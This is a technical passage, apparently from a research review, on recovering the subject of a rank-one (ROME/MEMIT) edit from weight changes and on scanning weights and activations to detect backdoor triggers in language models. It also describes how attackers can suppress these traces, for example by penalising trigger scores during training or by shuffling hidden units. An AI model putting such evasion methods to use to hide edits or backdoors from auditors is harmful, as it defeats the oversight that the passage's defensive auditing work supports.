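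After assembly, meaning seems to matter more. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys close to those of CounterFact subjects in Llama 2, leaving out passages that contained the subject. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a basketball passage ending in "Kobe". For the BMW Z3, it was a passage ending in "Toyota Celica", and for the American football player Emmitt Smith, it was a list of baseball pitchers. The similarity scores aren't on the scale of g, so they can't be used to tell how much of a Jordan edit would apply to Kobe Bryant. But the matches suggest that a search may return something similar to the subject, which could help an auditor work out what kind of person or thing to look for.

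### Aliases and descriptions

A different name for the same subject often fails to trigger the edit. Yan and colleagues describe an edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica, which can fail when the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia". Both names end in the same word, so their keys would be identical at layer 0 of GPT-J, like those of the two Afghanistans. By the edited layer, the preceding words have changed the key. The 61 per cent success rate for rephrased subjects suggests that only some aliases trigger the edit, so a searcher has to test each one.

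Descriptions triggered edits less reliably than names in informal tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J. The Eiffel Tower edit took effect only when the prompt named the tower. Another edit, which made French Jeff Bezos's mother tongue, took effect whenever the prompt contained his name, but not when "founder of Amazon" replaced it.

This fits the way keys form, because the description ends in "Amazon", and the key there needn't resemble the key at the end of "Jeff Bezos". Later layers may still connect the description with the man, but they come after the edited matrix. An auditor who recovers k* should therefore expect to find a name more easily than a paraphrase of it.

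An editor can also make a key by averaging the keys of many prompts that share a concept, instead of taking it from a name, in which case no single string is the right answer.

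## Why a key cannot be turned straight back into text

A model computes the key of a text in a single run, but no comparable calculation recovers the text from the key, so the searcher must look for words that produce it. This is hard mainly because there are so many possible strings, the recovered vector does not match the key of any real text, unrelated texts may score just as well as the right one, and getting a name partly right raises the score only a little. Researchers have recovered whole prompts exactly from a model's internal states, but their method needs far more information than an edit contains.

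### Counting the strings

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token strings and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ three-token strings. The table shows how long testing them all would take at 10,000 strings a second, for GPT-2 and for Llama 3.1, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

| Tokens in the string | Strings in GPT-2 | Time | Strings in Llama 3.1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
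| 1 | 50,257 | 5 seconds | 128,255 | 13 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 70 hours | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 19 days |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 400 years | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 6,700 years |
| 4 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 20 million years | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 860 million years |

More hardware helps only a little. A thousand machines at this speed would finish the three-token strings for GPT-2 in about five months, but the four-token strings would take them 20,000 years. Trying every string is therefore practical for one or two tokens, takes a great deal of computing for three, and is infeasible for anything longer, which includes many names.

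Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, though. Testing a million real names would take under two minutes. Each test takes equally long either way, so fast tests make the search fast only if the searcher can keep the list of candidates short or learn something from a failed test.

### Vectors that no text produces

Most vectors aren't the key of any text. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 entries, but the block computes it from a vector x with only 1,600. The keys for all possible values of x, including values no text produces, therefore lie on a curved surface of at most 1,600 dimensions in the 6,400-dimensional space. Texts reach only a finite number of points on that surface, because the context window limits their length.

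ROME's k* is an average of keys, and the average of several points on a curved surface generally lies off that surface. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a closely related result for hidden states, the vectors that a model passes from layer to layer. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states. Under mild assumptions, the probability that a steered state equals the state of any ordinary prompt is zero, even when the added vector is the difference between two averages of ordinary states. The theorem doesn't cover k*, but the same reasoning suggests that no text has exactly k* as its key. The p-ROME variant is an exception because it takes the key from a single prompt.

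This is a minor obstacle for a search that accepts a near match. The theorem rules out an exact match but doesn't limit how close a text can come, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question for later work. In their experiments on three small models, choosing the token with the nearest state at each position usually recovered the original prompt, although no token matched the steered state exactly. ROME computes k* by averaging keys from texts that end in the subject's name, so the name will normally have a key fairly close to k*.

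The subject's key won't always be equally close to the average. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compares the subject's key in original and rephrased prompts at every layer from 5 to 25, over 500 cases, and concludes that ROME is sensitive to shifts between them. The worst case is a one-token subject at the start of a text, where Yang and colleagues found the key far from the average.

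So in practice, the searcher can't wait for a perfect match and has to decide how close a match needs to be. That is easy when one candidate scores far higher than the rest, and harder when many texts score about the same.

### Many texts with the same score

The condition g(k) = 1 is a single linear equation in 6,400 unknowns. Its solutions form a flat space of 6,399 dimensions, and k* is one point in it. Every point in that space gives the same firing strength, so firing strength can't distinguish k* from the others. This is why a key in the earlier two-entry example could fire at full strength while pointing in a very different direction from the subject's key.

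Whether real texts reach those other points is a separate matter. A rough calculation suggests that they seldom do so by chance. The average of `kᵀC⁻¹k` over the text used to estimate C is exactly the number of entries in a key, 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. If k* is about as unusual as an average key, the mean of g² over ordinary text is 1/6,400, and a typical g is about 1/80, or 0.0125. A token that fired at full strength by accident would be 80 times above the usual level. (Averaging over prefixes probably makes k* less unusual than a single key, which would raise the typical g somewhat.)

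The values Hu and colleagues measured between pairs of subjects have heavy tails, which means extreme values are more common than a bell curve would produce. If g followed a bell curve, accidents of this size would effectively never happen. The number of possible strings also matters. If one three-token string in a billion triggered the edit at full strength (an invented share), GPT-2 would have about 127,000 triggers of that length alone, and the edited subject might be only one of them.

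A search for a hidden trigger can find text that works without recovering the original. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, in which the organisers fine-tuned a language model to produce 100 chosen outputs, each in response to ten secret triggers. Entrants were given all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. The winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 for making the model produce the right outputs, so it found working triggers almost every time. But it scored 0.167 for matching the secret triggers, and randomly chosen sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17.

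An optimiser that started from one of the secret triggers could often find a better trigger nearby. The same could happen with a rank-one edit. Because g can exceed 1, a search for the highest firing strength can pass over the subject's name and return a text that fires at 1.3.

The comparison is imperfect because the entrants worked backwards from an output, whereas an auditor examining a rank-one edit has a direction from inside the model. The auditor can also score texts by their cosine with k*. A cosine of 1 fixes every entry of the key up to its overall length, while g = 1 fixes only one combination of the entries. Unrelated texts are therefore much less of a problem with the cosine, at least when a candidate scores close to 1, but at 0.5 many different keys are still possible.

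Finding some trigger is therefore not the same as finding the edited subject, and an auditor can't stop at the first text that works.

### Little reward for half a name

Most searches start from a poor guess and improve it step by step. This works only if a partly correct guess scores better than a wrong one.

If the correct last token of a two-token name in GPT-2 noticeably raises the score on its own, the searcher can try all 50,257 last tokens, keep the best one, and then try all 50,257 tokens in front of it. That is 100,514 tests, which take about ten seconds instead of 70 hours. For a three-token name, the same approach takes 15 seconds instead of 400 years. But if the score stays near zero until every token is right, a failed test rules out one string and gives no hint about the next, so the searcher has too many strings to test even though each test is quick.

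The reward for a correct ending must also exceed what wrong tokens reach by chance. If g follows a bell curve with a typical size of 0.0125, the highest of 50,257 wrong tokens would reach about 0.05, and heavier tails would raise this further. A correct ending with a reward of 0.03 would then be hard to distinguish from wrong tokens.

It is unclear how much a correct ending improves the match with the key at the edited layer. Most of the values that Hu and colleagues measured were close to zero, so most wrong names probably produce almost no match. But there are signs that some produce a partial match, such as the one between Michael Jordan's key and a passage ending in "Kobe".

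This suggests that the score may depend more on meaning than on spelling, which is a problem for a search that changes one token at a time. To get from "Kobe Bryant" to "Michael Jordan", the search has to pass through something like "Michael Bryant" or "Kobe Jordan". If these score lower than "Kobe Bryant", the search gets stuck on the wrong player.

The lack of partial reward is the biggest obstacle because it makes each extra token multiply the search effort rather than add to it. It doesn't affect single-token subjects, and it is worst for compositional ones.

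### Recovering text exactly with SipIt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost always give different internal states, and recover prompts exactly from those states. At first sight, this recovery method is what the searcher needs.

The theorem covers models that, like GPT-2, process text from left to right. It assumes a finite vocabulary and context window, and components that are real-analytic, meaning that near every point, each function equals its Taylor series around that point. The initial weights must be drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, no two prompts have the same hidden state at their last token.

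The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights for which the distance isn't zero. Randomly chosen weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final state. Training keeps that probability at zero, because a gradient step doesn't map a region with volume to a set without any.

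Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also doesn't cover weights rounded to a few bits. In practice, there were no collisions in about five billion pairwise comparisons of 100,000 prompts, or in tests of compressed models.

The theorem is about hidden states, but similar reasoning should apply to keys once attention has brought in the earlier tokens. It can't apply at layer 0 of GPT-J, where the key depends only on the last token. At the layers that ROME edits, it suggests that two names shouldn't have exactly the same key in the same context, but their keys could still be close together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between the final states of any two sampled prompts was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.129 in the middle layer.

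The recovery algorithm, SipIt, works from left to right and needs the hidden state at every position of the prompt:

1. At the first position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the observed state.
2. It keeps that token and tries tokens at the second position, where the state depends only on the known first token and the unknown second one.
3. It continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

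Recovering a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens therefore takes at most T × V tests. For 20 tokens in GPT-2, this is about a million tests, although there are around 10⁹⁴ strings of that length. SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first, so it usually needs far fewer tests.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, a tenth of them random token sequences. It recovered every token, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also succeeded but took over an hour. On compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, SipIt recovered all 50 ten-token prompts after trying about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary at each position. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) developed a gradient-based method for the same task in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. They also ran the published SipIt code on 100 other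 prompts, and it recovered all of them perfectly.

### Why SipIt doesn't work on an edit

SipIt is fast because it has a separate target for every token, so it can confirm the first token before it searches for the second. A rank-one edit provides a target only for the last token of the name. ΔW doesn't record the states at the earlier positions, so the searcher can't confirm the earlier tokens one by one.

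For a three-token name in GPT-2, SipIt would need at most 150,771 tests if it had the states at all three positions. With only the last state, the searcher has to guess all three tokens before making a comparison, so the worst case is again 1.3 × 10¹⁴ strings. If the first two tokens are already known, testing every possible third token takes five seconds.

The one target the edit provides is also less precise than SipIt requires. SipIt tolerates errors in the observed state only if they are smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. An edit gives the direction of a key, but not its magnitude. The key is averaged over random prefixes that the searcher doesn't know, and the direction has further error if C is only an estimate. The searcher also doesn't know how many tokens the name has, whereas SipIt is given the prompt's length. When Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt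 on steered states, it found no match at the first token for any prompt on any model.

In principle, the last state contains enough information to identify the whole prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues note this but leave efficient recovery from that state alone to future work. Such a method would still need an exact state from a single text, and an averaged key is not one.

Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the attacker has a list of candidate subjects that includes the right one. They consider this realistic because an attacker can narrow the list by topic or current news. They suggest that future research try to recover a subject without a list, perhaps with gradients.

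## Testing lists of names and single tokens

A searcher with a list of names can compute a key for each name with one short run of the model and see which key is closest to k*. This avoids having to turn a key back into text. If there is no list, the searcher can do the same with the tokens in the model's vocabulary, which is small enough to test in full but consists largely of pieces of words.

### Ranking a list of names

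Sun and colleagues use the same procedure for one edit and for many:

1. Decompose ΔW and count the singular values that aren't zero. This gives N, the number of edited subjects.
2. Undo the covariance matrix, decompose the result, and collect its N strongest right-hand vectors as the columns of a matrix V.
3. Put each candidate name into a fixed sentence, "The mother tongue of … is", run the unedited model, and take the key k at the last token of the name.
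4. Score the candidate by `ρ = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖`.
5. Return the N candidates with the highest scores.

The score ρ is 1 for a key in the span of the edited keys and 0 for a key orthogonal to that span. For a single ROME edit, ρ is the absolute value of the cosine between k and k*.

MEMIT changes several layers, but the procedure uses only the shallowest one. Everything before that layer is identical in the edited and unedited models, so the edit can't have altered that layer's keys.

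The candidates' keys don't depend on the edit, so the searcher can store and reuse them for any other edit to the same layer of the same model. Processing ten million names takes about 17 minutes at 10,000 names a second. In GPT-2 XL, their keys would fill 128 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

For MEMIT, Sun and colleagues prove that the procedure returns exactly the edited subjects under four assumptions. The list must contain every edited subject, and C must be invertible. The edited keys must be linearly independent, and so must the output changes. Each edited subject's key, computed in the fixed sentence, must also make a smaller angle with the recovered space than any other candidate's key. This last assumption comes close to assuming the result, so only experiments can show whether the method works.

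### How often the right name comes first

Sun and colleagues tested three models: GPT-J, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They drew the edits at random from the first 2,000 entries of CounterFact or zsRE and used the subjects of the same 2,000 entries as the list. They measured recall, the share of edited subjects among the N highest-ranked names. Guessing would give a recall of about 0.0005 for one edit and 0.05 for 100. The results for CounterFact were:

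| Model | ROME, 1 edit | MEMIT, 10 edits | MEMIT, 50 edits | MEMIT, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Recall was also 1.00 for ROME edits on zsRE. For batch edits made with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, recall ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 across both datasets.

Each figure for ROME comes from only five single edits. With five successes in five attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as 55 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Pooling all 30 ROME edits raises this lower bound to about 90 per cent, if the edits can be treated as independent.

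The batch results are indirect evidence that ROME's true rate is high, because a batch should be harder to decode than a single edit. 100 keys span a space of 100 dimensions, and a wrong name's key can overlap with any of them. For a random vector with 6,400 entries, ρ is typically about 0.0125 with one edit and 0.125 with 100. Real keys share common directions, so wrong names will score higher, but a single edit should still be easier to decode.

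The choice of sentence hardly matters. Sun and colleagues tested five sentences, including "The detailed address of …" and "We know that …", on batches of 100 edits, and recall never fell below 0.93. One of them, "…, who is …", puts the name first, which should matter only for one-token names.

Recall also stayed at 0.94 or above when Sun and colleagues applied up to ten batches of 100 edits in succession. That test is easier than it looks if the list still had 2,000 names, because picking 1,000 of them at random would give a recall of about 0.5.

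A realistic list would be much longer than 2,000 names, so Sun and colleagues enlarged theirs to ten million with names from IMDb, the film database. The largest drop in recall was from 0.99 to 0.96. With 100 edits, a recall of 0.96 means that only four wrong names out of ten million reached the top 100.

This test covered only MEMIT with 100 edits, not ROME. A single edit covers a smaller space, so wrong names are less likely to match it, but just one that scores higher than the subject would push the subject out of first place. This would hardly affect an auditor who reads the top 50 names. The added names belong to people, whereas many CounterFact subjects are places, companies or products. If the keys of people differ from those of companies, adding ten million names of people does little to test the search for an edited company.

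### When the name is missing from the list

In all these experiments, the true subject was on the list. If it is missing, the procedure still ranks some name first, so the searcher needs a way to tell whether the top name is a real match.

The searcher can use the unedited model to estimate what cosine to expect from a correct match. This involves taking a few hundred known names, computing an averaged key for each as ROME does, and comparing it with the key of the same name in the fixed sentence. Comparing each averaged key with the keys of the other names on the list shows how high the best wrong name usually scores. If the two ranges are well apart, a top score in the lower range means that the subject is probably missing from the list. The best wrong score rises with the length of the list, so this check should use the full list.

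The top names may be useful even when none of them is right. Yan and colleagues found that the closest unrelated text to Michael Jordan's key was about another basketball player, so a list without Jordan might put several basketball players near the top. The searcher could then add more basketball players and rank the list again.

Finding a rare subject depends almost entirely on having its name on the list. The searcher computes the key from the name itself, so each name takes one test, however many tokens it has and however rarely it occurs in ordinary text. An obscure name could still be harder to pick out if its key depends mainly on its last few tokens, because other names with the same ending would then score almost as high. The recall figures are averages over all subjects, so they don't show whether the misses were obscure names.

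Aliases need their own entries, but even if each of the roughly seven million article titles in English Wikipedia had five aliases, testing them all would take just over an hour.

Compositional subjects can be tested from a list like any other subject, since each test uses the complete name. If an edit was made from the averaged key of a concept, no name is the right answer, though the highest-ranked names might hint at the concept.

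### Scanning the whole vocabulary

The tokenizer's vocabulary is always available and lists every token. The best evidence on scanning it comes from backdoors, in which a trigger phrase switches a model into unwanted behaviour. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but came with correct answers.

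Khilar's scan compares the weights of the suspect model with those of a harmless fine-tune of the same base model. It never runs the suspect model. For each token t, Khilar put the token after five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", ran the base model, and averaged the vectors x(t) that reached a given matrix. The raw score is the size of the output when this average passes through the weight difference:

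`s(t) = ‖ΔW x(t)‖`

Khilar averaged this over the matrices that read the token's vector in each attention or feed-forward block. Computing the vectors for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the same vectors work for any later suspect.

The raw scores are almost useless for finding a trigger. Khilar ranked all tokens by raw score in two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the score therefore reflects the base model, where some tokens point along directions that any fine-tuning tends to change.

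To remove this shared part, Khilar computed the same score for the differences between pairs of harmless fine-tunes and recorded each token's mean μ(t) and standard deviation sd(t). The final score is how far the suspect lies above that normal level:

`z(t) = (s(t) − μ(t)) / sd(t)`

Five harmless fine-tunes and one more as a reference are enough, and they needn't have been trained on the same task. Khilar scored three models both ways, and a trigger token ranked first on all three with the standardised score but on none with the raw score.

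Khilar scanned layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, gave each token its highest z across these layers, and discarded tokens with fewer than three letters or any non-letter characters. After fixing these rules, Khilar tested them on triggers not used to develop the score. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase.

The scan returns a single token rather than the whole phrase. For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". For "Cobalt registry", it returned "registry" in one training run and the fragment "obalt" in two others. An auditor can often guess the rest of the phrase from that token, but "obalt" is more helpful than "registry".

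The 14 successes also occurred under favourable conditions. The models had at most half a billion parameters, the task was artificial, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97 per cent of prompts, so the scan had found a trace of the trigger rather than the weights that implement the backdoor. An attacker can also suppress this trace. When Khilar penalised the raw score of the trigger's tokens during training, the scan missed both backdoors tested, and they worked as well as before.

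A second scan suggests that the approach also works outside language models. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 840 backdoored LoRAs for an image generator. A LoRA is a small add-on that changes a weight matrix by a low-rank amount. The scan put every token into four short templates, such as "a photo of …", and measured how strongly the LoRA responded. A trigger token ranked first in 89.4 per cent of cases and in the top five in 99.4 per cent, counting any single token of a longer trigger as a success. The scan took between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds. It ranked tokens without correcting each one against harmless models, so Khilar's standardisation isn't always necessary.

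They also explain why training leaves such a trace. For one training example, the gradient of a weight matrix is a column δᵢ times the row hᵢᵀ, where hᵢ is the vector that enters the matrix. If the same trigger token appears in many examples, its vectors resemble their average h̄, and the changes add up to roughly:

`ΔW ≈ −η (Σ δᵢ) h̄ᵀ`

Here η is the learning rate. This is a column times a row, as in a rank-one edit, but the row is the trigger's average vector rather than `k*ᵀC⁻¹`.

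### Scanning for a rank-one edit

The scan is simpler after a ROME edit because the only matrix to examine is the edited one, and its input is the key. For ΔW = σuvᵀ, the raw score of a token with key k is σ|v·k|, which takes one dot product per token. ΔW is the whole edit, and subtracting it restores the original model, so the concern that the scan finds only a trace doesn't apply.

If the searcher doesn't know the sign of v, the tokens with the most positive and the most negative dot products are both worth reading. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) scores both signs of each rank-one adapter and keeps the better one, but that choice requires knowing the trigger.

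Standardisation may matter less than it did for Khilar, because ROME's C⁻¹ already gives little weight to the directions that ordinary keys share. Some tokens with unusual keys could still score high for almost any edit. The searcher can correct for this without training any models, by computing the key directions of a few hundred unrelated names and recording each token's usual score. Khilar tested only full fine-tunes, so it is unclear how much this would help with a ROME edit.

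Each token needs some text in front of it. Across 12 of Khilar's models, scoring tokens without context found the right word in eight, while scoring them after the five sentence openings found it in all 12. When Liu and Zhang left out their templates, the share of backdoored LoRAs they detected fell from 97 to 59 per cent.

If the subject is a single token, such as "cheese", the scan should find it because the vocabulary includes every candidate. A subject with several tokens, such as "Eiffel Tower", is much harder to find than a backdoor trigger. Fine-tuning can change how the early layers process every token of the trigger, so any of those tokens may be detectable. A ROME edit contains only the key at the subject's last token, so the scan can find at most that token. There is no reason to expect "Eiffel" to rank high, and "Tower" will rank high only if its key in a neutral sentence still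 resembles its key after "Eiffel".

### Growing a phrase from its best tokens

A high-ranking token can be the start of a longer search. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranks all single tokens, keeps the best 20, tries adding every token in the vocabulary to each of them, and again keeps the best 20. It repeats these last two steps until the score improves by less than 5 per cent.

If one scan of the vocabulary takes time T, growing a phrase to J tokens with a shortlist of 20 takes about:

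`T + 20T (2 + 3 + … + J)`

Each number in brackets is the number of positions where a new token can go. A three-token phrase takes 101 scans, or about eight and a half minutes for GPT-2 at five seconds a scan. The search for a name starts from its last token and only has to add tokens on the left, which reduces this to 41 scans, or about three and a half minutes.

Li and colleagues looked for backdoors in language models used as classifiers, for instance to judge whether a review is positive. Their search took about 1,400 minutes per model because their score depends on the model's answers to many prompts. In two sets of ten models with the trigger "Tell me seriously", they recovered 25 of the 30 trigger tokens in one set and all 30 in the other.

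This success depended on correcting the score. In one poisoned model, the raw score favoured words that are positive anyway, such as "Effective", and ranked "seriously" only 830th, so a shortlist of 20 would have dropped it at the first step. Li and colleagues added a penalty for tokens that push the model's internal state towards ordinary positive reviews, which raised "seriously" to second place. Without the penalty, the same search recovered only 5 and 8 of the 30 tokens.

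A search for an edited name also starts by keeping only the tokens that fire most strongly by themselves. If the firing strengths of wrong tokens follow a bell curve with a typical size of 0.0125, the ending of the name must reach about 0.042 by itself to enter the top 20 of GPT-2's vocabulary. Keeping 1,000 tokens lowers this threshold to about 0.026, but searching for a three-token name then takes almost three hours. A longer shortlist therefore helps if the ending has a weak effect, but not if it has no effect until the rest of the name is in place, which could be true of "University of Washington".

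To search for a person, the searcher can combine whole names instead of tokens. Pairing 10,000 first names with 100,000 surnames gives one billion candidates, which take about 28 hours to test at 10,000 a second. This works even if the surname doesn't score well by itself, and it covers private individuals who appear on no public list. However, the searcher must rank a hundred times more names than Sun and colleagues tried, and many of these share a surname and may have similar keys.

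## Scanning running text for high activations

A searcher who has no idea what the edit concerns can run the model over a large amount of ordinary text and read the passages where the edit fires most strongly. This can find names that nobody thought to put on a list. Ordinary text contains names, aliases and descriptions in natural contexts, so any hit with a firing strength near 1 is already a trigger. The scan's main weakness is that it can't find a name that never occurs in the text.

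### How the scan works

1. Cut the corpus into passages that overlap slightly, and run the model on each one up to the edited layer.
2. At every token, compute the dot product v·k, where v is the right-hand vector from the decomposition of ΔW. With an estimate of C, also compute the cosine between k and k*.
3. Keep the few hundred highest scores with the words around them. If the sign of v is unknown, keep the lowest scores too.
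4. Keep a random sample of tokens from each lower range of scores.
5. Remove near-duplicates and look for a name or topic that the remaining passages share.

The overlap lets the searcher ignore the first few tokens of each passage, where keys are unreliable, without losing any text.

Step 4 guards against reading too much into a few extreme examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used a language model to explain what activates a feature (a direction inside a model that seems to respond to one kind of text), then tested how well the explanation predicted which other texts would activate it. For one feature, the explanation based on the top examples was too narrow and had an accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 93 per cent when the examples came from the whole range. For a feature about food, the top examples led to 89 per cent accuracy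 and the whole range to 54 per cent. An edit has a single subject, so the top hits should matter most for naming it. The lower ranges are more useful for finding where the edit fires partially.

Running GPT-2 XL up to layer 18 takes about 1.2 billion arithmetic operations per token. A graphics card that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would process 100 million tokens in about 20 minutes. Splitting the text into 256-token passages that overlap by 32 tokens adds about a seventh to that time.

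Scoring one direction takes 12,800 operations per token, so scoring a thousand in the same pass adds only about 1 per cent to the computing. Collecting the directions before the scan is best, because storing the keys of 100 million tokens for later would take 1.3 terabytes at 16-bit precision.

### Setting a threshold

Raw scores depend on the unknown length of d, but dividing each one by the root mean square of all the scores in the scan cancels that length. A token that receives the full edit then has a normalized score of `√(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)`, which is about 80 in GPT-2 XL if the subject's key is as unusual as an average key. In that case, a token that receives 30 per cent of the edit has a score of 24. If scores were normally distributed, the highest score among 100 million ordinary tokens would be about 5.6.

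Real scores have heavier tails, so the searcher should measure the background distribution instead of assuming it. As in the vocabulary scan, the key directions of a few hundred unrelated names can serve as controls in the same pass, as long as those names don't occur in the corpus. Their highest scores show how high scores can get when the subject is absent. If the edit's highest score is well above them, the corpus probably contains the subject or another strong trigger.

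Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, also use ordinary text to set thresholds, but their goal is to catch triggers as users type them. They apply the usual subtraction and decomposition to two matrices in each layer of a fine-tuned model, the attention output and the down-projection. From each matrix they keep the 20 strongest output-side vectors, the counterparts of u. Their monitor measures the cosine between each vector and the model's internal state at every token. It records each vector's lowest and highest values over about 50,000 ordinary chats, and flags any later chat that falls outside one of these ranges.

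If n chats come from the same source, each is equally likely to score highest and equally likely to score lowest, so the newest one has a 1/n chance of each. With t vectors, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A rank-one edit has only one vector, so after 50,000 chats the rate would be about 1 in 25,000.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests:

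| How the backdoor entered the model | Trigger | Triggered chats flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four types | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word, or two together | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned human feedback | One string | 99.8% | 0.7% |

In the weakest case, the three trigger words were "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low figure to the calibration chats, which often contained "2024" and "OpenAI" and so widened the normal range. This can only be part of the reason, because detection was still incomplete when they trained a similar model on three invented trigger words. The share of chats flagged before the answer began rose from 27 to 53 per cent, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only to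 70 per cent.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method as a search, running a million chats through a model and reading those with the most extreme scores. This search can find a trigger only if the calibration text contains it, and they state that their method "can only detect behaviors present in the calibration set". Monitoring, by contrast, works best when the trigger is absent from that text, because it then stands out when it appears later.

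The search found the topic when the text did contain it. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, 1.8 per cent of the extreme chats contained the words "harry potter", compared with at most 0.1 per cent for five other models.

### Which side of the weight change to use

The input-side score v·k is a better way to find what triggers a rank-one edit than watching the model's internal state for the output direction u, because that state can point along u for reasons unrelated to the edit.

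Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared the two sides as ways of finding triggers. They gave Qwen3.5-4B five backdoors, trained one of them in two ways, and ranked 72,558 vocabulary entries as possible triggers. For the input side, they used the directions to which the fine-tuned matrices had become most sensitive.

| Trigger | Rank using the input side | Rank using the output side |
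|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 811 | 1,216 |
| "DEPLOY-7" | 112 | 13,539 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 625 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 1 | 30,565 |
| Any prompt about classical music | 2 | 3,009 |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | 1 | 1,800 |

In the two cases where the input side did poorly, the top candidates were "hate" and "whale", which came from the answers the models had learned to give. This shouldn't happen with ROME, because its key direction doesn't depend on the new object.

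A control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers also ranked the triggers high in the last four cases. The input side of a fine-tune therefore shows what the model learned to detect, which doesn't necessarily activate the backdoor.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared ways of finding the hidden behaviour. The weight method translates output-side vectors into words. The activation method does the same with the average difference between the two models' internal states at the start of 10,000 ordinary texts. The output method counts which next tokens the fine-tune makes more likely in 1,000 ordinary texts. For a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales, the best version of each method ranked a whale-related word as follows:

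| Version of the backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Hidden units shuffled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read the internal state trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Across the ordinary and trace-free backdoors, the weight method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The results come from one model size and one training run per backdoor, so small differences in rank mean little.

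A rank-one edit resembles the trace-free backdoor in that it hardly fires on ordinary text, so comparing the two models on such text reveals little. Subtracting the models' weights is a better start. An attacker could hide the edit by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but fills the weight difference with noise. After a ROME edit, an auditor could probably undo a simple shuffle, because ROME doesn't change W_fc and each row of W_fc still has an exact match in the original model.

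### When the subject is rare

If a name occurs at random, on average once every M tokens, a scan of n tokens contains it at least once with probability 1 − e^(−n/M). For a name that occurs once per billion tokens, this probability is about 10 per cent in a scan of 100 million tokens and about 39 per cent in a scan of 500 million.

| One mention per | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens | 500 million tokens | 3 billion tokens |
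|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 63% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100 million tokens | 10% | 63% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 billion tokens | 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 10 billion tokens | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| Time for GPT-2 XL | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 hours |

These figures are optimistic, because mentions of the same name come in clusters. If an obscure person appears ten times in one article and nowhere else, a rate of one mention per billion tokens means one article per ten billion. The chance of finding that person in 100 million tokens is then 1 per cent, rather than the 10 per cent it would be if the mentions were spread out.

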